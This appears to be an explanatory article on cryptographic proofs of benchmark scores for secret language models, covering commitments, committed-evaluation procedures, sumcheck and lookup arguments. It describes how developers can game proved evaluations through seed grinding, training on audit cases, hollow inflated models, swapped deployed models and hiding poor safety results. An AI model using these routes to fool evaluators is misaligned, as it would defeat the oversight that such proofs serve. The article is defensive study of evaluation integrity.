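# Cryptographic proofs of evaluation results for confidential large language models

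## What a proved evaluation states

A cryptographic proof of an evaluation result is a file that lets anyone check that a particular AI model earned a particular score on a particular test, without seeing the model. The developer produces the file, and a regulator, customer or outside researcher runs a short program that accepts or rejects it. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers introduced in the 1980s and which a small research field has applied to machine learning since 2020.

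If a company announces that its new language model scored 84 per cent on a benchmark but keeps the model private, nobody else can rerun the test, and the company could have invented the number. Access through a website or programming interface helps only partly, because customers can't tell which model they are using. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a vendor tunes a model for safety at some loss of performance, reports the safety results, and then serves customers the untuned version. Some models, such as résumé screeners or systems that police forces run internally, have no public interface at all.

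### The parts of an evaluation

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, which are called the model's *weights*. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy or retrain the model, which is a large part of why companies guard them.

The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or a fragment of a word. The formula gives a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. *Sampling* picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers in two runs. A computer generates the random picks from a starting number, the *seed*, so using the same seed again gives the same picks.

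An *evaluation suite* is a set of tests together with the rules for running and grading them. A grader assigns each answer a grade, and a scoring formula turns the grades into the announced score.

### Commitments, proofs and soundness

A *commitment* is a short published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. To commit to its weights, a developer feeds them into a public function along with a random number and publishes the output. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires the function to be both hiding and binding. Hiding means that the published value leaks nothing about the data. Binding means that nobody can feasibly find different data that fits the same value, so the developer can't swap in another model later.

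A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. The *prover* (here the developer) holds the secret data, called the *witness*, and the *verifier* checks the proof. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true statement should always convince the verifier. *Soundness*, the property that matters to someone who distrusts the developer, means that a verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, so small that no realistic number of attempts would help a dishonest prover.

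Luck and colleagues ask for a stronger version, *knowledge soundness*, under which a prover who gets a proof accepted must hold a valid witness. This matters for evaluations because some setting of the weights very likely answers every question on a given test correctly. A proof that such weights merely exist would therefore be of little use, and the proof must show that the developer has them.

Many of these proofs start as interactive protocols. Over many rounds, the prover sends commitments, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover responds. A cheating prover fails because it cannot predict the challenges. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes the verifier so that the developer doesn't have to repeat this exchange with everyone who doubts its score. The prover instead computes each challenge by applying a hash function, a public function whose outputs look random, to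 the messages so far. This produces a single file that anyone can check at any time. The hash must also cover the whole public statement, including the claimed score. Otherwise, a cheating prover can alter the statement without changing the challenges.

The usual security argument for the Fiat-Shamir transform treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard proof protocol that people also use in practice. For every choice of hash function, it shows how to construct a computation and an accepting proof of a false result about it. It also shows how to rewrite any computation into one that behaves identically, then "prove" that the rewritten version gave any chosen output. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier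 finds this exciting as theory but expects no real-world breaks from it, because the rigged computations are so contrived. That is reassuring if a neutral party wrote the computation, but less so if the developer who wants a good score also translates the model into the form that the proof system needs. In that case, a verifier has a reason to inspect the translation.

### The claim as a relation

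These pieces are enough to state "our model scored *s*" exactly. Let W be the weights, D the tests d₁ to dₙ with their reference answers, r the seed, G the grader and A the scoring formula. Let C(W), C(D) and C(r) be the commitments to W, D and r. The developer claims the following.

> Given C(W), C(D), C(r), the sampling rule, G, A and s, the prover knows W, D and r that match the commitments, such that:
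>
> 1. for each test dᵢ, the model with weights W, run under the sampling rule with seed r, outputs the answer yᵢ;
> 2. G(dᵢ, yᵢ) = gᵢ, the grade for that answer;
> 3. A(g₁, …, gₙ) = s.

Cryptographers call this a *relation*, a yes-or-no condition on a public statement paired with a secret witness. G and A are public here, but a developer could hide them behind commitments as well. The model's architecture, meaning the shape of the formula without its numbers, usually belongs in the public statement. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes it a declared public input, and South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs reveal the general type of model.

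As an example, suppose a suite has three questions: what is 17 × 6, which planet is closest to the Sun, and what is the chemical symbol for tin? For simplicity, suppose also that every answer is one token. The sampling rule divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each candidate token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. It then computes a number uᵢ in that interval from the seed and the question's position, and picks the token whose segment contains uᵢ.

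On the arithmetic question, the model gives "102" a probability of 0.90. Since u₁ = 0.42 is below 0.90, the model outputs "102". On the planet question, it gives "Mercury" a probability of 0.97 and outputs it because u₂ = 0.08 is below 0.97. On the last question, "Sn" has a probability of 0.55, "Ti" 0.30 and "Tn" 0.15. The seed gives u₃ = 0.71, which lies between 0.55 and 0.85, so the model outputs "Ti", the symbol for titanium. The grader compares each answer with the reference and returns 1, 1 and 0. The score is the share of correct answers, so s = 2/3.

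| Part | In the example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights W | the numbers in the model | secret; C(W) is public |
| Tests D | three questions with reference answers | public here; a private suite would show only C(D) |
| Sampling rule | the line from 0 to 1 | public |
| Seed r | the source of 0.42, 0.08 and 0.71 | public, or secret behind C(r) |
| Answers yᵢ | "102", "Mercury", "Ti" | secret |
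| Grades gᵢ | 1, 1, 0 | secret |
| Grader G and formula A | exact match; share correct | public |
| Score s | 2/3 | public |

The verifier learns that the model missed one question but not which one. If the score had been 3/3, anyone could have read all three of the model's answers off the public reference list, because a zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide what the proved statement reveals.

With a different seed, for which u₃ = 0.30, the third answer becomes "Sn" and the same weights score 3/3. Both scores are correct, and the developer could prove either. A developer who privately tries many seeds and reports only the best run (seed grinding) therefore still has a valid proof. A developer who wants to look harmless on a test of dangerous skills can likewise report the lowest-scoring run, so a low proved score shows only that the model did no better in that run.

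The relation also omits timing, so a developer could look at D, build W to suit it, and still satisfy all three conditions. South and colleagues concede that a provider could train a model to game a benchmark and that this model would pass every check. The procedure around the proof has to establish the order of events. In a *committed evaluation*, published commitments fix the model, the tests, the sampling rule, the grading rule and the scoring formula before the run.

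### The 2024 framework and its costs

Researchers were proving the accuracy of secret models before today's chatbots existed. Zhang and colleagues started this work in 2020 with decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. They proved the accuracy of a tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 samples in 250 seconds. In *zkCNN* (2021), Liu, Xie and Zhang proved one prediction of an image-recognition network with 15 million weights in 88.3 seconds and extended the method to prove the network's accuracy on 20 images. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), by Kang and colleagues, added protocols for checking the accuracy of a model that a company hosts as a paid service, with financial incentives for honesty.

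South and colleagues turned this into a general scheme for evaluations, which is the usual starting point for the idea of a proved benchmark score. They acknowledge that the earlier papers presented accuracy proofs as an application, but claim that theirs is the first framework that works for neural networks in general, with a detailed account of who might cheat and what to publish.

Software first converts the model from ONNX, a standard file format, into a *circuit*, a long list of simple arithmetic constraints that can all be satisfied only if the computation is correct. The same step generates a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The developer then chooses a test set and runs the model on it as usual. For each test input, the developer generates a proof that keeps W secret but reveals the input, the output and H(W), a hash of the weights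 that serves as the commitment. A user who receives an answer from the deployed model can later challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produce it. This later proof shows that the provider has a model that can give the answer, but it doesn't show that this model gave it at the time.

South and colleagues offer three ways of packaging the individual proofs. The developer can bundle them, which exposes the model's outputs and lets anyone compute the accuracy. Outsiders could also use the outputs to look for flaws the developer didn't report, such as a face recogniser's lower accuracy on some groups, but a competitor could use them to train an imitation of the model. The developer can instead add a circuit that checks all the proofs at once, which takes more computation and still exposes the outputs. The third option is a custom circuit that releases only the final score.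 Only the custom circuit matches the relation above, which keeps the answers and grades secret.

The proofs also depend on a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates shared random parameters and destroys the secret values behind them. Anyone who kept those values could undermine the proofs. South and colleagues rely on a public ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their share.

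The paper's own measurements give the cost of one proof for one run of each model:

| Model | Weights | Proving time | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (VAE decoder) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

Some of the researchers work at EZKL, the company behind the toolkit they tested, and they ran everything without graphics processors. Checking a proof is quick even in the worst case, at 2.69 seconds for nanoGPT. Producing one takes much longer, and the time depends on the number of operations, so the number of weights is a poor guide to it. NanoGPT took about twenty times as long as an image generator with four times its weights. Three years earlier, *zkCNN* had handled a model sixty times the size of this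 nanoGPT in a fraction of the time by specialising in one kind of network. South and colleagues' method handles more kinds of network but is slower.

For a language model, one run produces one token. Proving a 100-token answer from this nanoGPT would take about 77 hours, although the developer can generate the whole answer first and then prove its tokens in parallel. Memory was the tighter limit. The original test machine had a terabyte, enough to hold the proving key of a model perhaps four or five times larger. The largest model in the experiments of Liang and colleagues has 13 billion weights, 52,000 times as many as this nanoGPT, and they report 131 seconds for the operations they measured at that size. Proof methods have therefore improved considerably since 2024, but South and colleagues ruled out frontier models for their own system.

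### What a language model adds

Randomness is another gap, in addition to size. An image classifier gives the same output for the same input, and South and colleagues wrote their claim for a fixed function of input and weights, with no random seed. The image generator in their tests does use randomness, but they proved only the computation after the random step. A language model builds its answer from a series of random choices, each depending on all the earlier ones, so a proof has to cover the choices and their order as well as the formula.

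Liang and colleagues avoid this by proving the model's *loss* on a text that an auditor supplies, which measures how little probability the model gave to each token that came next. In the tin example, the loss on the correct answer is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60, whatever the seed. This method requires no sampling or grading. However, loss describes how well a model predicts a given text, while most announced scores describe what it wrote.

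Grading a model's output is easy when the answer is a digit or a multiple-choice letter. An essay or a medical explanation has no single reference answer, so developers often use a second language model to grade it. This *judge model* becomes part of G, and the proof must also cover its weights and sampling.

Programming tests add a difficulty because the grader has to execute the code that the model wrote. South and colleagues ran nanoGPT on a sample of HumanEval, a benchmark of this type, and found that bundling the token proofs was simple because anyone could then read the code and run it. Keeping the code secret while proving that it works is, in their words, "much harder", because the proof would have to cover every token in the right order and the execution of the program too. In evaluations of AI agents, the agent searches the web or calls other software during a run, and the responses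 enter the *transcript*, the full sequence of tokens in the run. No computation on W can reproduce what a web server sent back, so the relation needs another input and some evidence of where it came from.

A suite of 1,000 questions with 1,000-token answers comes to a million tokens. At the 2024 rate for nanoGPT, a model with a quarter of a million weights, one machine would need about 88 years to prove that many tokens.

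## Fixing the model, the tests and the rules before the run

A valid proof shows that certain weights earn a certain score on certain tests, but it doesn't show whether the developer chose the weights or the tests first. A committed evaluation establishes the order through dated, public steps. An *auditor*, such as a regulator or an outside testing firm, chooses the tests and checks the proof.

1. The auditor and the developer fix the rules. These are the prompts, the sampling rule, the grader, the scoring formula and the *harness*, meaning the tools, memory and control code wrapped around the model.
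2. The developer publishes C(W), the commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor draws the tests and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model.
5. The developer proves the score.
6. The developer publishes the score together with the proof.

### What goes wrong in a different order

A developer who sees the tests before committing to the weights can train the model to memorise the answers. Luck and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that saves money by denying claims and gets the auditor's test cases in advance. The insurer adds those cases to its training data with the correct answers, then surrounds each one with slightly altered copies labelled "deny". A decision tree trained normally on this data gets every audit case right and denies almost everyone else.

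In tests on six standard datasets, one variant of this attack produced a model with over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit cases and under 30 per cent on fresh cases from the same source. A proof of the audit score would still be valid, and so would a proof that the insurer trained the model honestly on its data. Adding extra copies of the audit cases to the training data also defeats common statistical checks for suspicious data. The main experiments use decision trees, with preliminary results for neural networks, but a language model has far more room to store answers.

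Luck and colleagues examined nine published proof schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the published descriptions give too little detail about timing for a definite verdict, but they suggest using public test data, which a developer can study in advance. The 2020 decision-tree system by Zhang and colleagues is one of these three.

The remedy is to commit the weights first and then draw the tests at random from the population of cases that the auditor cares about. The score then also supports a conclusion about cases outside the test. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 10 per cent and draws 10,000 cases. With a margin δ of 2 points, the model passes under Luck and colleagues' rule if it gets at most 12 per cent of the cases wrong. A model with a true error rate of 10 per cent or less will then almost always pass, and one above 14 per cent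 will almost always fail. The chance of a mistake in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nδ²) for n cases, which is below one in a thousand here. With 1,000 cases, the same reliability requires a gap of about 12 points between the two error rates, instead of 4.

This calculation assumes a supply of fresh cases. Many language-model benchmarks are fixed lists of questions that anyone can download. No ordering of the steps helps with these, because the questions were available before training began. A private list has the same problem after its first use, since the developer has to see the questions to run them. Hiding the reference answers doesn't solve the problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes a contestant who learns only the score of each submission on 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The contestant combines guesses that happened to score slightly above half, and raises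 the score from 50 to 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions.

The developer can also hide answers in the harness. In the three-question suite, a developer who writes the system prompt after seeing the tests can include the sentence "the symbol for tin is Sn", and unaltered weights will then score 3/3. The rules, like the weights, must therefore be fixed before the developer sees the tests. The order of the rules and the weights matters less. If the rules are fixed first, the developer can train the model to use a particular answer format or to give answers that a particular judge model scores highly. A developer who fixes the weights first can pick prompts that suit the model, but this is often just competent testing.

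Choosing the scoring formula after the run is worse. The developer could look at the grades 1, 1 and 0, decide that the chemistry question was ambiguous, drop it, and prove a score of 2/2. The random numbers used in sampling must also be chosen late, to prevent seed grinding. A developer who announces a score before having the proof gets the publicity even if they never produce the proof.

### What zkLLMPoT certifies

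Liang and colleagues build this order into their proof system, zkLLMPoT. The auditor first chooses the *objective* (the formula for the score) and an acceptance band (the range of values that counts as a pass). The developer then turns the architecture and the objective into a circuit and commits to the weights. The auditor sends the test texts only after the developer has done this.

The developer runs the model, commits to the score and to the intermediate values of every layer, and proves that each layer was computed correctly, one at a time from the output back to the input. The auditor checks that each layer's proved input matches the proved output of the layer before it. Without this check, the developer could give valid proofs for layers computed on unrelated numbers. The auditor accepts if every check passes and the score is in the band.

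The default score is the model's loss on the auditor's text. For tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

v = −Σ mᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The number mᵢ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that don't, such as those in the question.

Other objectives can use the same circuit with a different final step. As a fairness check, the auditor can compare the loss on texts about two groups of people. The auditor can also measure the loss on one document, since an unusually low value suggests that the document was in the training data. For a safety check, the auditor can write refusals to harmful requests and measure the probability the model assigns to them. Like any loss, this probability doesn't show what the model would write by itself.

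Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so a well-placed acceptance band could be used to distinguish the specialised model from the original. For a new task, someone first has to measure comparable models to find out where to set the band.

The circuit covers the steps from tokens to loss: looking up each token's vector, matrix multiplications, attention (which combines information from different positions in the text), normalisation, activation functions and softmax. It doesn't cover sampling, generated answers or tool use. It doesn't cover training either, despite the phrase "proof of training" in the paper's title, so the developer could have obtained the weights in any way.

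The evidence that the system works is also incomplete. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately, on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models, and added up the times. Their experiments don't include a certified score for an actual model, and they plan to release the code after peer review.

### How a small model can pass for a large one

A weight commitment fixes the numbers in the model, but it doesn't show where they came from, how the model behaves on inputs outside the tests, or how much of the model affects its output. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a developer can take a small model, declare a much larger architecture, and produce valid proofs for the larger one.

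A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, which passes through a stack of layers. The number of layers is the model's depth, and the length of the list is its width. Each layer computes a correction F(x) from the hidden state x and outputs x + F(x). The attack has two versions, one for depth and one for width.

The developer can fake depth by adding layers and setting the weights in their correction steps to zero. F(x) is then always 0, so each new layer passes x along unchanged. A 6-layer model becomes a 12-layer model that gives exactly the same answers.

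Faking width is harder because the numbers in the hidden state affect one another. The developer repeats the hidden state, so that (3, −1) becomes (3, −1, 3, −1). Most layers first normalise the hidden state by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both lists have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the short one becomes (1, −1) and the long one becomes (1, −1, 1, −1), and the copies stay identical. The developer then arranges the larger weight matrices so that each copy goes through the small model's calculation separately. Attention still gives each position in the text the same weight as in the small model, because the attack lengthens the list for each token without adding tokens.

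In some models, the developer must correct the last step, which turns the hidden state into probabilities. Many models reuse their token vectors for this step, multiplying each vector by the hidden state to get that token's raw score. With two copies of everything, all the raw scores double, which makes likely tokens even more likely. In the tin example, the probability of "Sn" would rise from 0.55 to about 0.73, so the random number 0.71 would select "Sn" instead of the small model's answer, "Ti". The developer prevents this by halving the hidden state just before the final multiplication.

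Some models mark each token's position with a fixed public formula that depends on the model's width. This older design blocks the width attack because, for a wider model, the formula doesn't produce the repeated copies the attack needs. Many current models mark positions in other ways that the width attack can accommodate, and the depth attack works on both kinds of model.

Gong and colleagues used zkGPT, an existing proof system for language models, to test both attacks together on a 6-layer model with a width of 512, which they declared as a 12-layer model with a width of 1,024. Answering a prompt took the same time as with the small model alone, while an honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to read the prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token. Producing the proofs took about 4.8 times as much computation as for the small model, almost the same as for the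 honest large one. A dishonest provider therefore saves money on ordinary traffic and pays for the extra computation only when someone requests a proof.

The attack does not break the proof system, because the committed weights define a function of the declared shape and that function gives the proved answers. The evaluation score also remains valid. The hollow model and the small model inside it give the same answer to every question when they use the same random numbers, so they have the same score, and a customer who relied on that score gets a model that achieved it.

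The attack matters when someone relies on a model's size, for example if a price or a legal duty depends on the number of weights. Gong and colleagues quote explanations by two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, that wrongly suggest such proofs confirm a model's size. The conference reviewers thought the motive for inflating size was weak, since customers often judge models by the quality of their answers. A regulator is more likely to worry about a developer who understates a model's size to escape a rule. The attack doesn't help such a developer, because the proved computation must fit within the declared architecture, which sets an upper limit on the size.

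Gong and colleagues considered requiring a proof that the weight matrices aren't all zeros, but this adds overhead and doesn't stop the attack, since the width attack already fills its matrices with copies of ordinary weights. To rule out every construction, the developer would have to prove that no smaller model gives the same answers, which Gong and colleagues doubt is feasible in general.

### From the tested model to the deployed one

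The product that customers use can differ from the weights behind C(W). After the evaluation, the developer may release a newer checkpoint (weights saved after more training), compress the weights to save money, add a hidden system prompt, or install a filter that blocks some requests. Each of these can change the product's answers without invalidating the evaluation proof.

The natural remedy, as South and colleagues proposed, is for the developer to prove that its answers on live traffic come from the same committed model. If the developer switches to a new checkpoint, it can't produce these proofs, so it has to commit to the new weights and repeat the evaluation.

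If a provider commits only to the weights, it can still change the system prompt without being detected. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a single public identifier that commits to the weights, their number format, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. For each response, the provider proves that it holds a record of a computation that matches the identifier and produced that response. The customer adds a fresh random value to each request so that the provider can't reuse an old answer and its proof.

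Song commits to system prompts and weights separately, because prompts may change more often, and combines both commitments in the identifier. A new prompt then doesn't require a new commitment to the weights, but it still changes the identifier, which doesn't show which part is new. To reuse an old score, an auditor would need proof that the weights are the same and would have to judge whether the score still applies under the new prompt.

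Systems such as zkLLMPoT prove a copy of the model in whole-number arithmetic, and this copy can give slightly different results from the version that runs on the company's servers. Song's method also deals with this mismatch, by checking the server's own arithmetic and allowing for rounding errors.

To limit the proving work, the verifier sees proofs for only a random sample of each response's computation. At the default setting, just under half of the computation, or just under half of the tokens, could be wrong without the proof failing. Song chose this limit to catch providers who save money by sending requests to a cheaper model, which gets nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering the limit to one tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the proving work. But a developer hiding a dangerous ability may need to change only a few tokens, and Song explicitly excludes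 such small changes from the guarantee.

The first version also excludes filters that run as separate models, although a provider could commit to a filter under its own identifier. Evaluating a product without its filter can make it look more dangerous than it is, while evaluating it with the filter shows little about the underlying model. The rules fixed before the run should therefore specify whether the filter is on. Song is an independent researcher, and the preprint's main tests use a model with 0.6 billion weights, so the method is far from covering a large company's traffic.

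### Evaluations that never appear

A developer can follow every step correctly for ten evaluations and publish only two of the results. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of failing each of ten independent safety evaluations. It has an 89 per cent chance of failing at least one, but it will almost always pass at least two, and the developer can publish those. Both proofs will be valid, and nobody outside the company will be able to tell that it ran eight other evaluations.

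A developer can also test many models and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few favoured companies could do this in private on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Commitments alone don't prevent this, because a developer can commit to 20 variants before the tests and later reveal only the one that scored best.

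A public register of planned evaluations would let anyone check which ones have no published proof. Before the auditor draws any tests, the developer would enter the weight commitment, the rules, the method of drawing the tests, the number of runs and a deadline for the proof.

Researchers in other fields already do something similar, called *preregistration*, and some AI researchers have adopted it. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers registered their protocol on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for choosing models that companies had not yet released. This kept them from picking models that happened to give the result they wanted. The rule admitted mid-tier chat models from four companies and excluded special-purpose variants. Six models qualified, and the researchers treated the first as the real test and the other five as follow-ups.

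A register for proved evaluations should also record what the result is supposed to mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. It would be useful for the register to include the number of harnesses and prompts tried.

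The register only works if developers gain nothing by leaving out the proof of a bad result. The simplest rule is to count a missing proof as a failure. If the developer is claiming an ability, it gets a score of zero. If the test is for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring, the auditor treats the model as if it had crossed the danger threshold.

This rule could penalize developers for honest mistakes, because evaluations often go wrong for mundane reasons. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) fixed its evaluation rules in advance and still logged 147 amendments and halted four defective launches. A workable register would let developers amend an entry freely until the auditor reveals the tests. After that, a developer who finds a fault would have to start again with new tests, and the abandoned attempt would stay on the public list.

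Developers can still test models privately before they register anything. This distorts the score very little if the auditor draws fresh tests after registration. A developer who tries 20 variants and registers the best one may have picked a variant that was merely lucky, but the luck doesn't carry over to new questions. Private testing does help a developer avoid subjects, for example by registering the mathematics test and skipping the one on biological weapons. To prevent that, someone other than the developer has to choose the evaluations.

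## Proving a language model's computation

All of these procedures assume that the developer can prove the first condition of the relation, that the committed weights produced the answers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does this for models with about 30 billion weights. The system proves that a committed model produced a given text from a given prompt, with every rounding step exactly as defined. Solberg works at MoonMath.ai, the company that released the code. Each proof in the current version leaks a little information about the weights, so Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public. A confidential evaluation would need protection beyond the steps described here.

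### One layer in whole numbers

Proof systems of this kind do arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime p, so results wrap around at p, like hours on a clock. With p = 17, 9 + 10 = 2 and −1 = 16. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a *field*, which means that adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing any two of them, except dividing by 0, gives another number in the set.

Companies normally run language models in floating point, a format for rounded decimals, so the developer first has to rewrite the model as an *integer model* that uses exact whole-number arithmetic. This changes some of its answers slightly. In Sable, weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, each entry of the hidden state is a 24-bit whole number, and p is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion.

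Each layer starts with *attention*. The layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value, for every position in the text. It multiplies each position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones to get one score per key. Softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to one, which the layer uses to average the values. After attention, a second block of matrix products processes each position separately.

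| Step | What the layer computes | How Sable proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Scales the hidden state to a standard size | Sumcheck for the sum of squares, lookup for the inverse square root |
| Queries, keys and values | Multiplies by weight matrices and rounds | Sumcheck for the products, lookups for the rounding |
| Position | Rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position | Public sines and cosines, lookups for the rounding |
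| Scores | Multiplies queries with keys | Sumcheck |
| Softmax | Takes exponentials and divides by their sum | Lookups, with a sumcheck for the sum |
| Attention output | Averages the values, multiplies by a weight matrix, adds the result to the hidden state | Sumcheck and lookups |
| Second block | Normalises again, multiplies by two matrices, applies an activation function to one result and multiplies the two together | Sumcheck and lookups |
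| Layer output | Multiplies by a last matrix and adds the result to the hidden state | Sumcheck and lookups |

### Matrix products and sumcheck

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a layer. *Sumcheck* lets a verifier check that C = AB without redoing the multiplication, by reducing the claim to a check at a single random point.

The method needs a way to evaluate a matrix "between" its entries. Number the two rows of a 2 × 2 matrix M with a bit x and its two columns with a bit y. The *multilinear extension* of M is the polynomial

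M̃(x, y) = (1−x)(1−y)M₀₀ + (1−x)y M₀₁ + x(1−y)M₁₀ + xy M₁₁.

When x and y are 0 or 1, this gives the matrix entries, but x and y can be any other numbers in the field too. A list f of 2ⁿ numbers works the same way with n bits instead of two:

f̃(r) = Σ f(x) · Πⱼ (rⱼxⱼ + (1−rⱼ)(1−xⱼ)), summed over all x in {0,1}ⁿ.

If two matrices differ in any entry, their extensions are different polynomials of low degree, which agree at only a small share of points. Comparing the extensions at one random point will therefore almost certainly reveal the difference. The extensions also obey the usual rule for matrix products, C̃(x, y) = Σₖ Ã(x, k)B̃(k, y), where k runs over the binary indices shared by the columns of A and the rows of B.

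For example, let p = 17, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product C has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). The prover commits to all three matrices before the check begins.

1. The verifier draws a random point, say x = 5 and y = 3. Here C̃(x, y) = 4 + 6x + 2y, so C̃(5, 3) = 40, which is 6 modulo 17.
2. The prover must now show that Ã(5, k)B̃(k, 3), added up over k = 0 and k = 1, gives 6. It sends this product as a polynomial in k, g(k) = (11 + k)(−4 + 11k) = 7 + 15k + 11k².
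3. The verifier checks the sum: g(0) + g(1) = 7 + 16 = 23, which is 6.
4. The verifier draws a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 5.
5. The prover states that Ã(5, 4) = 15 and B̃(4, 3) = 6. The verifier checks that 15 · 6 = 90, which is 5.

A claim about the whole product has become one claim about A and one about B.

Suppose the prover had changed the last entry of C from 12 to 13. C̃(5, 3) would then be 4 instead of 6, and the correct g would fail the check in step 3. The prover would have to send a different polynomial whose two values add up to 4, such as 7 + 13k + 11k². At k = 4 this gives 14, but the true values of A and B give 5. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a random k from this field reveals the change with probability at least 15/17. Sable draws these challenges from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, where a false claim has a negligible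 chance of passing.

With larger matrices, k has more bits, and the prover and verifier repeat steps 2 to 4 once for each bit, so a sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds. The prover's extra work grows with the number of entries in A and B, which is far smaller than the number of multiplications in AB.

Sable's prover runs the model forwards once and commits to the intermediate values. It then works backwards from the output. In each layer, sumcheck turns claims about the layer's output into claims about its input and its weights, and the claims about the input pass to the layer below. The bottom layer's input is the text itself, which the verifier has. The intermediate values for a text of 16,384 tokens come to about 600 billion numbers, too many to store, so the prover keeps only the hidden states between layers and recalculates the rest when it needs them.

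### Lookup arguments

Sumcheck works with sums and products. The exponentials in softmax, the inverse square root in normalisation, and nonlinear activation functions can't be written as short combinations of these. Instead, the designer publishes a table of correct input and output pairs, and the prover uses a *lookup argument* to show that every pair in the calculation appears in the table.

The prover can also use lookups to prove that it rounded a number correctly. The number c is a/2ᵏ rounded to the nearest whole number exactly when the remainder a + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏc lies between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1. For example, 13/4 = 3.25 rounds to 3, and 13 + 2 − 4 · 3 = 3 lies between 0 and 3. The prover shows that the remainder is in this range by looking it up in a table of the allowed values.

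Sable uses a lookup argument called LogUp, which the cryptographer Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. Let a₁ to a_N be the values looked up, T the table, and m(v) the number of times that the prover used entry v. LogUp checks the identity

Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v), where v runs over T.

If the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the prover looks up 1, 1 and 3, both sides are 2/(Z−1) + 1/(Z−3). If it also looks up 9, the left side gains the term 1/(Z−9), and no term on the right matches it. The verifier tests the identity at a random Z, which it draws after the prover has committed to the lookups and the counts. To look up an input together with its output, the prover merges them into one number with a random coefficient, which the verifier also draws after the prover has committed. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and proves each level of additions with another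 sumcheck.

LogUp is only safe when the number of lookups N is smaller than the field size p, because p copies of any number in the field add up to 0. With p = 17, a prover who looks up the illegal value 9 seventeen times adds 17/(Z−9) to the left side. This equals 0, so the false lookups don't change the sum. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times the size of its field. Solberg splits them into 726 chunks of at most 2³⁰ lookups each and gives every chunk its own counts.

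The proof of softmax combines the two methods. To keep the numbers small, the model subtracts each score from the largest score M before it looks up the exponential, so the prover also has to show that M is the largest. The prover names the position that has this score, and a lookup and a sumcheck confirm that the score there is M. The exponential lookups already prove that no other score is larger, because a larger score would give a negative difference and the table only has entries for differences of 0 or more.

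### Tying the claims to the weights

After the last sumcheck, the verifier must still check claims such as B̃(4, 3) = 6, where B is a secret weight matrix. A *polynomial commitment* makes this possible because it fixes a list of numbers and lets the prover prove the value of the list's multilinear extension at any point. An ordinary commitment wouldn't work, because the verifier would need the whole matrix to check it.

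In Sable, the prover treats the list as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at twice as many points as the list has numbers. This encoding is called a Reed–Solomon code. If two lists differ anywhere, their encoded versions differ in more than half of their positions, so a few random checks are enough to tell them apart. The prover stores the encoded list in a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes that lets it reveal one position and show that that position belongs to the original list. The commitment C(W) is a hash of the top levels of these trees.

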